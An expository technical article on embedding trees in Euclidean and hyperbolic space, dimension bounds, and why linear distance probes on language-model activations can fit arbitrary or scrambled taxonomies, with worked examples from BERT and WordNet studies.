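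If the distance is city-block instead of straight-line, the extra distortion can be made as small as we like. Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami (2011) proved in *Dimension reduction for finite trees in ℓ_1* that, for any fixed ε > 0, every tree of n nodes has a city-block copy with distortion at most 1 + ε in order log n dimensions. The number of dimensions grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ as ε shrinks.

### Could a tree fit into fewer dimensions?

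For point sets in general, the lemma's bound on the number of dimensions is about the best possible. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that for nearly every useful value of ε, some sets of n points need on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions, even if the map can be nonlinear.

They use the points to store information. They start with the unit vectors along a set of axes and add many more points, each a combination of a chosen subset of those vectors. The inner product of an added point with a unit vector is 16ε if the vector is in that point's subset and 0 otherwise. A map that keeps every squared distance within 1 ± ε changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so one can still recover every subset after the map. With too few dimensions, there wouldn't be enough distinguishable arrangements of points to store all the possible choices of subsets.

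The relevant hard case for trees is the star, since those hard point sets are not trees. A star's leaves are all the same distance apart in the exact copy. Dasgupta and Gupta cite a result by Noga Alon that any n points whose distances are equal to within a factor of 1 ± ε need at least order log n/(ε² log(1/ε)) dimensions. Ignoring constants, the lemma provides log(1/ε) times as many dimensions as a star is known to need, or 2.3 times as many at ε = 0.1. At very small ε, part of this excess is unnecessary, as Larsen and Nelson note that constructions from error-correcting codes fit nearly perpendicular vectors into fewer dimensions than the lemma does.

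*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the exact rate for general point sets. The required dimension is of order log(2 + ε²n)/ε², or n − 1 if that is smaller. Jain's map is linear, like a random projection, but it is fitted to the particular points. It halves the number of dimensions repeatedly and is adapted to the points at each step to keep the total error small. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, found the construction at the centre of the proof. For a thousand points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is 2.8 times smaller than in the older rate. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it can't replace the worked numbers in the table.

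A wide space can't hold every pattern of distances. Muravya, Bespalov and Vozianova (2026), in *Dimension Thresholds for Relative-Error Representations of Finite Metrics in Pseudo-Euclidean Spaces*, studied arbitrary sets of distances between 1 and 5. They allowed a less restrictive kind of space, in which some coordinates subtract from the squared distance instead of adding to it. Even there, for any fixed limit under 80% on the error in each squared distance, some sets of n points need more than (n − 1)/32 dimensions. For a million points, that is over 31,000 dimensions, compared with about 3,200 for a tree at 20% error. Trees need fewer dimensions because they have an exact squared-distance copy to project from, which many other patterns lack.

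A good fit to a tree therefore shows that the distances don't form one of these patterns that need many dimensions, though a good fit to a scrambled taxonomy would show the same.

### Do trained networks pack directions more tightly?

These estimates use random vectors. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) argues that training produces better ones. Guha measured the cosines between token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a network looks up for each token before its first layer. For each model, the paper takes the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as the amount of overlap the model tolerates.

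For Llama 2 7B, which has width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this number is 0.0645. With that value as ε, the usual Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimate allows only about 8 directions, and a version fitted to random vectors allows 277. The model has more than 277 token vectors, so Guha concludes that training packs directions far more tightly than chance would. Under a revised formula, the model's capacity is about 40 million directions.

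The comparison is flawed, though, because the lemma limits the cosine of the worst pair, whereas 2.3% of pairs, or nearly 12 million, would exceed Guha's number if the cosines followed a bell curve. By the same measure, random vectors of width 4,096 would score 2/64, or about 0.031. Llama 2's embeddings are therefore less perpendicular than random ones, which makes sense because related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" point in similar directions. The worst pair among 32,000 random vectors of that width would have a cosine of about 0.09.

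Token embeddings are also the wrong vectors for this purpose. In a squared-distance copy, the steps from parent to child must be nearly perpendicular, and those steps are differences between vectors. Some models in Guha's sample have token embeddings with a high average cosine, perhaps because the embeddings share a large common component. That component would cancel out of every difference, so the steps could still be nearly perpendicular.

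In a separate, more informative experiment in the paper, Guha started with random unit vectors and adjusted them over 5,000 steps to reduce the largest cosines. The formula fitted to the results gives a largest cosine of about 0.025 for 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.09 for random ones. For a star with 32,000 leaves, the relative error in the squared distance between two leaves equals their cosine, so the largest error would drop from 9% to 2.5%. In deeper trees, the errors along a path can add up, so small cosines alone don't guarantee the same improvement.

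So the paper gives no reason to revise the estimates for real models, but it shows that random vectors understate how much a space can hold. An arrangement tuned to a particular tree could do better than the figures in the table. Guha also cautions that capacity measures what is geometrically possible, and that a network may not use it.

### How a network could come to occupy that room

The random branch embedding depends on the tree even though its vectors are random, because whoever builds it has to know which nodes share which steps. Owl and eagle, for example, end up near each other because both positions include the same vector for the step from animal to bird.

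Suppose instead that every node got its own independent random vector. Any two nodes would then be about equally far apart, with squared distances that typically vary by only 2.2% at width 4,096. In a binary tree of depth 18, the tree distances range from 1 to 36. So if the raw distances between activations closely followed such a tree, they would be very hard to explain with unrelated random vectors, even though the space has plenty of room for the tree. Something would have to make related concepts share components, whether the network learned the taxonomy or only something that resembles it.

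Coenen and colleagues point out that the construction uses only local information, because each node is placed by adding a new random step to its parent's position. A network that represented an owl as "bird, plus whatever is specific to owls" would produce roughly this arrangement without computing the distance between an owl and a shark.

Coenen and colleagues also compared the construction with BERT. For a sentence about oil reserves, they drew flattened pictures of BERT's activations, the exact copy of the tree, a random branch embedding and a completely random placement. They saw a clear resemblance between BERT's picture and those of the exact copy and the random branch embedding. But they had already applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT's activations, which may have created some of the resemblance.

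## Does hyperbolic space make a recovered tree more informative?

Embedding a tree in flat space so that squared distances exactly match distances in the tree takes one dimension per edge. Hyperbolic space has enough room to fit any tree almost exactly in two dimensions, so some researchers have used hyperbolic distances to look for hierarchies in neural networks. But the extra room also makes it easier to fit a tree that the network never learned.

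### Room that grows like a tree

In a flat plane, a circle of radius r has circumference 2πr. In the hyperbolic plane, its circumference is 2π sinh r, which grows like eʳ. At radius 10, the flat circle has circumference about 63 and the hyperbolic one about 69,000. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so the hyperbolic plane has enough room for the nodes at every depth if the edges are long enough.

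The Poincaré disk is a map of this plane. It draws the whole infinite plane inside a circle of radius 1, at a scale that shrinks towards the rim. The hyperbolic distance between two points x and y on the map is

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / [(1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)] ),

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length on the map. A point nine tenths of the way to the rim is 2.9 units from the centre. At 0.999 of the way it is 7.6 units from the centre, and the rim itself is infinitely far away. The same formula works for a ball with more dimensions.

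De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, explain why this suits trees with an example of two points at equal distance from the centre. Suppose their directions are at right angles. In flat space, going straight from one to the other is always 29% shorter than going through the centre. In the hyperbolic plane, the shortcut saves at most

2 ln(1 / sin(θ/2)),

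where θ is the angle between the two directions. This doesn't depend on how far out the points are. At right angles it is 0.69 units, so for two points at 0.999 of the way to the rim, the shortcut is 14.5 units long and the route through the centre 15.2. The further out the points are, the less the shortcut matters. In a tree there is no shortcut at all, since the only route between two branches goes through the node where they meet.

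### Sarkar's construction

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, turned this property into a recipe for placing any tree. With the same hyperbolic length τ for every edge, it goes as follows:

1. Put the root at the centre of the disk and space its children evenly around it at hyperbolic distance τ. On the map, this is a circle of radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1).
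2. Pick a node that has a place but whose children don't. Reflect the whole picture so that this node moves to the centre. The reflection preserves every hyperbolic distance.
3. Divide the full angle equally among the node's neighbours. The parent already takes up one direction. Put the children in the others, at distance τ.
4. Undo the reflection, and repeat until every node has a place.
5. Divide all distances by τ, so that each edge counts as 1.

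Sarkar gives each child its own wedge of the hyperbolic plane. If the edges are long enough, all of the child's descendants stay inside its wedge. For a tree with three neighbours per node, any edge length above ln 3 ≈ 1.1 is enough. With edges this long, the tree is the minimum spanning tree of its own points, so a score that counts recovered edges would be perfect whichever tree we started from.

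Every edge has exactly the right length, so the only errors arise because the straight route between two nodes cuts across the bends in the tree path. In a binary tree, a node's three neighbours are 120° apart, and cutting across one bend saves at most 0.29 units. With edges of length τ = 10, a path of m edges is 10m units long and has m − 1 bends, so the straight route is at most about 3% shorter and the distortion is at most about 1.03, however deep the tree is. With τ = 100, the distortion is about 1.003. In flat space, a complete binary tree a million levels deep has a distortion of at least 2.4 in any number of dimensions.

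For trees with more neighbours per node, the angles are smaller and the edges have to be longer. De Sa and colleagues show that

τ = [(1 + ε)/ε] × 2 ln(2D/π)

keeps the distortion within 1 + ε, where D is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. In flat space, lengthening the edges would achieve nothing.

### The cost is numerical precision

When the edges are long, almost all the nodes lie very close to the rim of the disk. A point at hyperbolic distance R from the centre is drawn only about 2e^(−R) from the rim, so a computer needs about 1.44R bits to distinguish it from the rim.

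Take a binary tree of depth 18 with ε = 0.1. The formula gives τ = 11 × 2 ln(6/π) ≈ 14.2. The bottom nodes end up about 250 units from the centre, and their coordinates need about 360 binary digits. A standard double-precision number has 53. (The formula is cautious for binary trees. Edges of length 10 already achieve 1.03, but they still need about 250 digits.)

In general, De Sa and colleagues find that the number of digits is of order (ℓ/ε) log D, where ℓ is the number of edges on the longest path. Making the tree a hundred times deeper multiplies the number of digits by a hundred, while going from 3 neighbours per node to 300 multiplies it by about eight. They also prove that some trees, such as a root with many long chains hanging from it, need this many digits however the nodes are placed.

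Extra dimensions help with bushy trees, because they leave more room to spread out a node's children. With r dimensions, the bound is inversely proportional to r until r reaches about log D. After that, the bound depends only on the length of the paths. For the WordNet noun hierarchy, De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per coordinate in two dimensions but only 32 in ten.

van Spengler and Mettes reduced this cost in two ways. In more than two dimensions, there is no simple formula for spreading children evenly around a node, and De Sa and colleagues had put them at corners of a hypercube. van Spengler and Mettes instead adjust the directions numerically to widen the angle between each child and its nearest neighbour. Wider angles allow shorter edges, which need fewer digits. They also store each number as a sum of several ordinary floating-point numbers. This gives extra digits on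 GPUs, the processors that researchers use to train neural networks, which don't support the usual high-precision arithmetic.

### Why a good hyperbolic fit says little about which tree

Sarkar's construction needs only the tree as input, so a taxonomy with shuffled labels fits as well as the real one, just as it does in flat space. Low distortion is therefore evidence for WordNet over other taxonomies only if something limited where the points could go.

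van Spengler, Moskalev and colleagues (2025), in *HyperHELM*, made deliberate use of this. They were training a language model on mRNA, whose sequences consist of three-letter units called codons. Several codons can stand for the same amino acid, which gives a natural hierarchy. They placed this hierarchy in hyperbolic space first and then trained the model to match its outputs to those positions. The hierarchy was in place before the model had seen a single sequence.

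*Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020) presents an algorithm that works in the opposite direction, starting from a table of distances and building a tree to match. The paper treats the tree itself as the hyperbolic representation, because Sarkar's construction can always turn it into coordinates. If the distances are exactly those of some tree, the algorithm recovers that tree. This is a better way to find out which tree a set of distances contains, because the researcher doesn't supply the tree in advance.

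With few dimensions, a flat fit can be stronger evidence than a hyperbolic one. In five flat dimensions, a star with a thousand leaves has a distortion of at least 3, whereas the hyperbolic plane can fit it with a distortion close to 1. A close flat fit would therefore rule out more trees. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for hierarchies in language models, uses flat distance in five dimensions by default.

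The probe's map also limits which trees it can fit, whatever the size of the space. A probe has to apply the same map to every activation, so it can't place each node independently. A hyperbolic probe with a simple map could still fail on most trees, and we can only find out whether it does by experiment.

### Flat space catches up on WordNet

Much of the enthusiasm for hyperbolic space goes back to *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017), by Nickel and Kiela. They took 82,115 WordNet nouns and the 743,241 pairs in which one noun is a kind of the other, directly or through intermediate steps. They gave each noun its own coordinates and trained these to bring related nouns close together. The experiment measured how well each space can store a known hierarchy, and it didn't involve a language model. Hyperbolic space stored the hierarchy much more accurately than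 Euclidean space at every number of dimensions they tried.

Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got a very different result for flat space. These are the scores in mean average precision, as percentages:

| Dimensions | Flat, as first reported | Flat, retrained | Hyperbolic, retrained |
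|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 88.7 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 89.3 |

Hyperbolic space keeps its large advantage over flat space up to 20 dimensions. The two perform about equally at 50 dimensions, and flat space does better above that. On another measure, the average rank of a true relative among unrelated nouns, flat space already does better at 50 dimensions, with an average rank of 1.8 compared with 4.9 for hyperbolic space (lower is better).

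Bansal and Benton suspect that the original experiment kept the flat vectors inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that only hyperbolic coordinates require. When they imposed this limit, the score at 50 dimensions fell to 10.6. At 100 dimensions, a radius limit of 5 did no harm. The original researchers confirmed that some form of regularisation (a penalty or limit during training) had hurt the flat vectors, but didn't confirm which one. The limit probably stopped the training from pushing unrelated nouns far enough apart. The shape of flat space can't explain the effect, because shrinking a whole arrangement leaves the order of its distances unchanged.

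Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still cite the older result in their survey, *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, writing that Nickel and Kiela's two-dimensional hyperbolic model captured the noun hierarchy better than a 200-dimensional flat one. But the published comparison starts at five dimensions, and Bansal and Benton couldn't reproduce its flat scores. De Sa and colleagues did reach 98.9% on WordNet in two hyperbolic dimensions with their version of Sarkar's construction, but they built that placement directly from the tree and used hundreds of bits per coordinate.

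A hierarchy can also be represented with subspaces instead of points. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each noun by a subspace and reports better WordNet scores than points in either 10-dimensional hyperbolic space or 128-dimensional flat space.

For networks in general, flat and hyperbolic space seem to need similar numbers of dimensions if the aim is only to recover the links. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Nakis, Holm and colleagues (2025) searched for the fewest dimensions in which every linked pair of nodes lies within a fixed distance and every unlinked pair lies farther apart. Each node had two positions, one for each end of a link. With the same training objective, the two spaces needed the same number of dimensions for four of eight networks, and hyperbolic space needed one to three more for the other four. A road network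 with about a million nodes fitted into 16 dimensions of flat space.

These numbers are upper limits, because the search can get stuck before it finds the best arrangement, and most of the networks aren't trees. Still, if a million nodes need only 16 dimensions, recovering every link is much less impressive than it sounds.

### A hyperbolic probe for grammar

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on activations from BERT. The probe first applies a matrix, as Hewitt and Manning's does. A fixed formula then maps the result into the Poincaré ball, keeping each vector's direction but shrinking its length below 1. A second matrix follows, which Chen and colleagues note is redundant in theory but makes training more stable. They trained the probe to make the squared hyperbolic distance between two words match their distance in the sentence's grammatical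 tree.

The hyperbolic probe recovered a higher percentage of the edges in unseen sentences, as the table shows. ELMo is an older language model that, like BERT, adjusts each word's vector to its context.

| Input to the probe | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ELMo, word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
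| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 |

The hyperbolic probe had 64 dimensions here, which Chen and colleagues say is no more than the effective rank of Hewitt and Manning's flat probes. When they compared the two kinds at equal rank, the hyperbolic probe scored higher, especially at low ranks, and its scores stopped improving at about 64 dimensions. It also did better on long sentences.

The last two rows are the most useful for interpreting the result because they cover inputs with little or no grammatical information. If the hyperbolic probe were simply better at producing trees from any input, it should have scored higher on these too, but it scored slightly lower. This is decent evidence that the gain on BERT comes from something in BERT's activations. However, when Chen and colleagues trained the probes on tree distance and word depth together, the hyperbolic probe scored slightly higher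 on word order alone, 45.1 to 43.4.

They also showed that this safeguard can easily fail. When they added a GRU, a small network that reads the words in sequence, to each probe, the flat probe's score on ELMo's context-free word vectors rose from 20.1 to 68.4 and the hyperbolic probe's from 19.3 to 74.1. Both probes were now learning grammar themselves, and the hyperbolic one benefited more. So hyperbolic distance seems safe when the probe is a simple map, but with a more flexible probe it could exaggerate how much grammar a network represents.

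Chen and colleagues suggest that flat probes underestimate BERT because flat space is bad at modelling trees. That explanation doesn't fit a probe that squares its distances, because 64 flat dimensions can then hold an exact copy of any tree of up to 65 words, which covers nearly all sentences. Squaring also weakens the usual argument for hyperbolic space. A word 18 levels down should then be only √18 ≈ 4.2 units from the root. A circle of that radius in the hyperbolic plane is about 220 units around, but the bottom row of a binary tree of that depth has 262,144 nodes.

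The flat probe's lower score must therefore come from how well its distance formula matches BERT's activations. After a linear map, hyperbolic distances between BERT's activations follow grammatical trees somewhat better than flat distances do. When Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores moved towards those of the flat probe, as expected. They say they can't conclude that BERT's grammatical subspace is hyperbolic. Their baselines change the activations but keep the correct trees, so the results don't show how well the same probe would fit BERT's activations to scrambled trees.

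### Hyperbolic models that stay almost flat

Some researchers build hyperbolic space into the network itself. Vision-language models such as MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP place images and captions in hyperbolic space during training. General concepts, such as "animal", are meant to sit near the centre, and specific ones, such as "golden retriever", further out.

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, checked whether seven released versions of these models use the space in this way. The effect of curvature on a vector depends on u = √c × ρ, where c is the strength of the curvature and ρ is the vector's length. Close to the centre, every curved space is nearly flat. Hyperbolic space stretches distances there by a factor of u/arsinh(u), which reaches 1.10, a stretch of 10%, at u = 0.84. The largest u they found in any of the models was 0.37, a stretch of 2.2%.

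The models' designers had set a minimum curvature of 0.1, so Kim and colleagues retrained the models with a much lower minimum, and the curvature fell further. In HyCoCLIP the vectors grew longer to compensate, leaving u at about 0.2, and in MERU u dropped from 0.30 to 0.18. The curvature falls partly because of a training objective meant to teach the models which concepts are more general. It draws a cone around each general concept and penalises specific concepts that fall outside. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, which reduces the penalty without positioning the concepts any more correctly. But the curvature also fell, more slowly, when Kim and colleagues removed this objective.

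They then looked for a hierarchy in the lengths of the vectors. They predicted the distance between two classes in a concept tree from the angle between their vectors, and adding the difference in length did not detectably improve the prediction. They also counted how often a specific class had a longer vector than its general category, using 100 such pairs. In the released models, the true pairs differed from randomly reshuffled pairs by at most about 5 percentage points, which was within the range of chance.

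That test could reliably detect only a difference of about 13.5 points, so it could have missed a weaker ordering. A separate test found a small difference in length between general and specific concepts within the branches of one MERU model. The angles carry information about which concepts are related, but flat space has angles too.

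## When can a trained distance probe fit any taxonomy?

The embedding theorems let us place each node wherever we like to fit the tree. A distance probe has less freedom, because the activations are already fixed and the same matrix B must transform all of them. Even so, in a network of width d, it can usually fit any taxonomy of up to d + 1 words, including a scrambled one. For a width of 4,096, the limit is 4,097 words.

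### Every tree or none

A set of n activations x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, each with d coordinates, is affinely independent if the differences x₁ − x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ − x₀ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four if they don't lie on one plane. At most d + 1 points in a d-dimensional space can be affinely independent. If n ≤ d + 1, random points from a normal distribution are affinely independent with probability 1.

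Now choose any target positions y₀, …, yₙ₋₁ at all. If the activations are affinely independent, some matrix B moves them into exactly this arrangement, up to a shift of the whole picture. The proof is a formula. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the differences xᵢ − x₀, and Y the matrix whose columns are yᵢ − y₀. Then set

B = Y X⁺, where X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The inverse in the formula exists because the columns of X are linearly independent, and multiplying out gives X⁺X = I. Therefore BX = Y, so B maps every difference between activations to the chosen difference between targets.

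Any tree with n nodes can be embedded in n − 1 dimensions so that the squared distance between two points equals the tree distance between their nodes. If we use these points as the target Y, the probe's distance ‖Bxᵢ − Bxⱼ‖² equals the tree distance for every pair of words. The tree enters the formula only through Y, so the same activations fit any tree, with the words assigned to its nodes in any order.

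Affine independence is also necessary for an exact fit. In an exact squared-distance copy of a tree, all n − 1 edges are mutually perpendicular, so the points are affinely independent. A linear map can't turn affinely dependent points into independent ones. For a given set of words, a full-rank linear probe can therefore fit either every tree exactly or none, so a perfect fit to the training words is no evidence for one tree over another. This theorem needs no assumptions about language or what the network learned.

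Training can also find the fit. The probe's squared distances are linear in the entries of A = BᵀB, so fitting a full-rank probe is a convex problem in A, and every local minimum is global.

### Four words and two taxonomies

Here is an example at the limit, with four words and a width of 3:

- animal: (1, 2, 1)
- bird: (2, 2, 2)
- fish: (2, 3, 1)
- owl: (1, 3, 1)

In the true taxonomy, bird and fish are kinds of animal, and owl is a kind of bird. Its exact copy puts animal at (0, 0, 0), bird at (1, 0, 0), fish at (0, 1, 0) and owl at (1, 0, 1). The columns of X and Y are the differences from animal, for bird, fish and owl in that order. X is square here, so its pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse:

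```
      1   1   0              0   0   1             1   0   1
X =   0   1   1      X⁻¹ =   1   0  −1       Y =   0   1   0
      1   0   0             −1   1   1             0   0   1
```

For the nonsense taxonomy, make owl the root, so that animal, bird and fish are all kinds of owl. Only Y changes. The two probes are:

```
     −1   1   2               0  −1  −1
B =   1   0  −1        B′ =   0   0   1
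     −1   1   1               1   0  −1
```

| Pair | Raw squared distance | After B (true taxonomy) | After B′ (everything is an owl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal–bird | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| animal–fish | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| animal–owl | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bird–fish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bird–owl | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| fish–owl | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both fits are perfect. The raw distances match the true taxonomy badly, because bird and owl start out as the farthest pair but should be adjacent. The recipe fits all 16 trees that four words can form. The number of possible trees rises to 1,000⁹⁹⁸ for a thousand words.

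The same effect occurs in regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Each row of B contains the weights of a regression that predicts one coordinate of the target positions from the activation. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that a regression with as many linearly independent predictors as data points fits its sample perfectly, even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome.

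A special case also appears in metric learning, the study of how to learn a distance from examples. In *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017) point out that if each item's input vector lies along its own axis, learning a distance is the same problem as placing the items freely.

### Why a lower rank helps less than expected

An exact fit to n words needs a probe of rank n − 1, and researchers often use far lower ranks. A probe of rank 64 cannot fit a scrambled taxonomy of 1,000 words exactly, but a good approximate fit is still possible.

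We can build an approximate probe of lower rank by following the exact map B with a random projection R, a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/k. The product RB is a probe with rank at most k. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for any tree, a rank of order log n/ε² is enough to keep every squared distance within a factor 1 ± ε of the tree distance. With 4,000 words and an allowed error of 20%, a rank of about 1,900 is enough, compared with 3,999 for an exact fit.

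The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma bounds the error for every pair, including the worst. Researchers usually report a correlation over all pairs, and a high correlation needs a much lower rank than that bound does. *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012) gives the distribution of a squared distance after a random projection, and squared distances in a random branch embedding follow the same distribution. At rank k, a tree distance of t becomes a random squared distance with mean t and variance 2t²/k.

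Suppose the tree distances have mean μ and standard deviation σ over all pairs. The covariance between the tree distance and the probe's distance is σ², because the projection's errors average out to zero at every t. The variance of the probe's distance is σ² plus the average of 2t²/k, which is 2(μ² + σ²)/k. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2(1 + μ²/σ²)/k).

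For a taxonomy whose path lengths have mean 12 and standard deviation 4, this simplifies to 1/√(1 + 20/k):

| Rank k | Expected correlation with any chosen tree |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.96 |

These figures are estimates of an average over random projections. A single projection can do better or worse, since all the pairs share it. A trained probe could probably do better than these estimates, because R does not depend on the tree, whereas training can keep the directions in which the tree varies most. So if a researcher trains a rank-64 probe on 1,000 words in a network of width 1,024 and gets a correlation of 0.87 on those words, a probe trained on a scrambled taxonomy could have scored as well.

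Coenen and colleagues found that a random projection can lose little accuracy in practice. They classified the senses of ambiguous words by comparing BERT's activations with the average activation for each sense. Accuracy was 70.7% with a random probe that kept all 768 dimensions and 68.0% with one that kept only 64. A trained 64-dimensional probe reached 70.2%.

A low rank can also be mistaken for a discovery about the network. Hewitt and Manning let B be a full square matrix by default, then lowered its rank, and found that ranks above 64 or 128 recovered grammatical trees no better. They found it curious that all three models they tested needed about the same rank. The trees may be part of the reason, because an exact copy of the tree for a 50-word sentence takes 49 dimensions, whichever model supplies the activations.

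### Counting the free numbers

A d × d matrix B has d² entries, but the distances depend only on A = BᵀB, which is symmetric and so has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers. The remaining freedom in B only rotates the points, which doesn't change any distance.

The number of pairs among d + 1 points is also d(d + 1)/2. Since the squared distances are linear in A, fitting d + 1 words means solving as many linear equations as there are unknowns, 524,800 of each at width 1,024. If the activations are affinely independent, the equations have exactly one solution. With fewer words, there are more unknowns than equations, and many different probes fit perfectly.

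The largest tree that a rank-64 probe can fit exactly has 65 nodes, because an exact copy of a tree with n nodes needs rank n − 1. This limit is far lower than a count of free parameters might suggest. A probe of rank k has kd − k(k − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 63,520 for k = 64 and d = 1,024. That is more than the number of pairs among 356 words, but fitting a tree of that size exactly would take rank 355.

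Parameter counts are a better guide to how much data a probe needs. Jain and colleagues studied distances learned from comparisons such as "item 1 is closer to item 2 than to item 3". They proved that when inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a number of comparisons roughly proportional to rank times width is enough to predict new ones. In their simulations, the number required grew linearly with both rank and width.

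Verma and Branson (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics*, studied distances meant to separate two classes. They proved that without assumptions about the data, the number of training pairs must grow in proportion to the width, d. Their hard case uses d + 1 points that are all the same distance apart, because a suitable matrix can collapse them into any two groups.

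### More words than dimensions

Beyond d + 1 words, a linear probe can't fit any tree exactly. The fit gets worse gradually, though.

For regression, the decline has an exact formula. The usual score is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the distribution of R² when the predictors are irrelevant to the outcome. With d predictors, a constant term and n data points, the mean R² is d/(n − 1). The mean is 1 when n = d + 1, where the fit is exact, and close to d/n for larger n.

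Fitting a linear map to chosen target positions takes one such regression per coordinate. If the activations are independent normal vectors, they span a random d-dimensional subspace of the n − 1 dimensions in which the targets can vary. The best linear map then recovers, on average, a fraction d/(n − 1) of the variance of the target positions, whatever the tree.

At width 4,096, this share is 82% for 5,000 words, 41% for 10,000 and 5% for the 82,115 WordNet nouns in Nickel and Kiela's experiment. These averages follow from a theorem for random vectors and fixed targets, but they are only estimates for a real probe. Real activations aren't random vectors, and the probe is trained on distances instead of positions, so training can produce whichever arrangement is easiest to reach. Still, fitting capacity is a much less plausible explanation for a high correlation on 80,000 words than for one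 on 1,000.

The limit of d + 1 words does not apply if the probe is a neural network instead of a matrix. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for any n different inputs. With one such network for each target coordinate, a probe can place any number of words in any arrangement.

A probe can be made more flexible without adding parameters. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) kept the matrix B but replaced the distance applied after it with one that levels off for distant words. The new probe recovered more grammatical edges than the linear probe in all six languages they tested (62.8% against 58.0% in English). They conclude that BERT encodes some syntax nonlinearly. But the new squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe can't match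 long tree distances, and in four of the languages another probe correlated better with them.

### What reduces the capacity in practice

As a precaution, researchers often reduce the activations to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, before training the probe. A probe on p components can fit at most p + 1 points exactly. This restricts the probe far more than a rank limit does. A rank-64 probe can also fit at most 65 words exactly, but training fits its 64 directions to the tree, using 63,520 free numbers at width 1,024. Principal components depend only on the activations, so a probe on 64 of them has only 2,080 free numbers. For 1,000 random vectors, the share of the target variance that the probe can fit falls from 100% at full width to about 6% with 64 components.

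*What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses this reduction as a control for probes that detect single concepts, varying the number of components from 1 to the full width. A probe with less capacity can be almost as accurate if the information is present in a simple form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained quadratic probes, which have nearly the same number of parameters as a full-rank distance probe, to tell singular from plural in a model of width 512. The full probe had 131,841 parameters and was 91.7% accurate. After a reduction to 64 components, it had 2,145 parameters and was 90.0% accurate.

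*H-Probes* goes further and keeps only 10 components, which hold about 90% of the variance in most layers. The language models in this experiment had to find paths through small trees with randomly assigned labels. A rank-5 probe on 10 components has 40 free numbers and is fitted to the distances along paths from about 500 training responses. Keeping 50 components instead raised the correlation substantially. The researchers take this as a sign that the hierarchy extends over more directions, but the larger probe also has 240 free numbers.

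The other 10% of the variance matters for the exact-fit theorem. Activations can be affinely independent even if they lie very close to a lower-dimensional space. If the third coordinate of every activation in the four-word example were 100 times smaller, the exact fits would still exist, but the third column of each probe would have to be 100 times larger. The probe would then also magnify any noise in that coordinate 100 times more.

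The same problem arises as the number of words approaches the limit. For n words and width d, if the activations are random normal with variance 1 in every coordinate, the squared entries of the smallest exact B sum to S/(d − n) on average, where S is the sum of the target positions' squared distances from their centre. At width 4,096, the denominator is 3,096 for 1,000 words and 96 for 4,000, so each word requires about 32 times as much squared weight.

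*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case of near-dependence. In some layers of a language model, one token's activation is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so a single direction accounts for most of the total size of the activations. This is less of an obstacle for a distance probe if the researcher leaves that token out, because the remaining activations may still vary in many directions, and any component they all share cancels when the probe subtracts one activation from another.

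A penalty on large weights rules out fits that depend on magnifying small differences. White and colleagues tried two such penalties on A, the sum of its squared entries and its trace. The trace penalty also favours a low rank. Verma and Branson proved that if the size of the learned matrix is limited, the amount of data needed can depend on that size instead of the full width.

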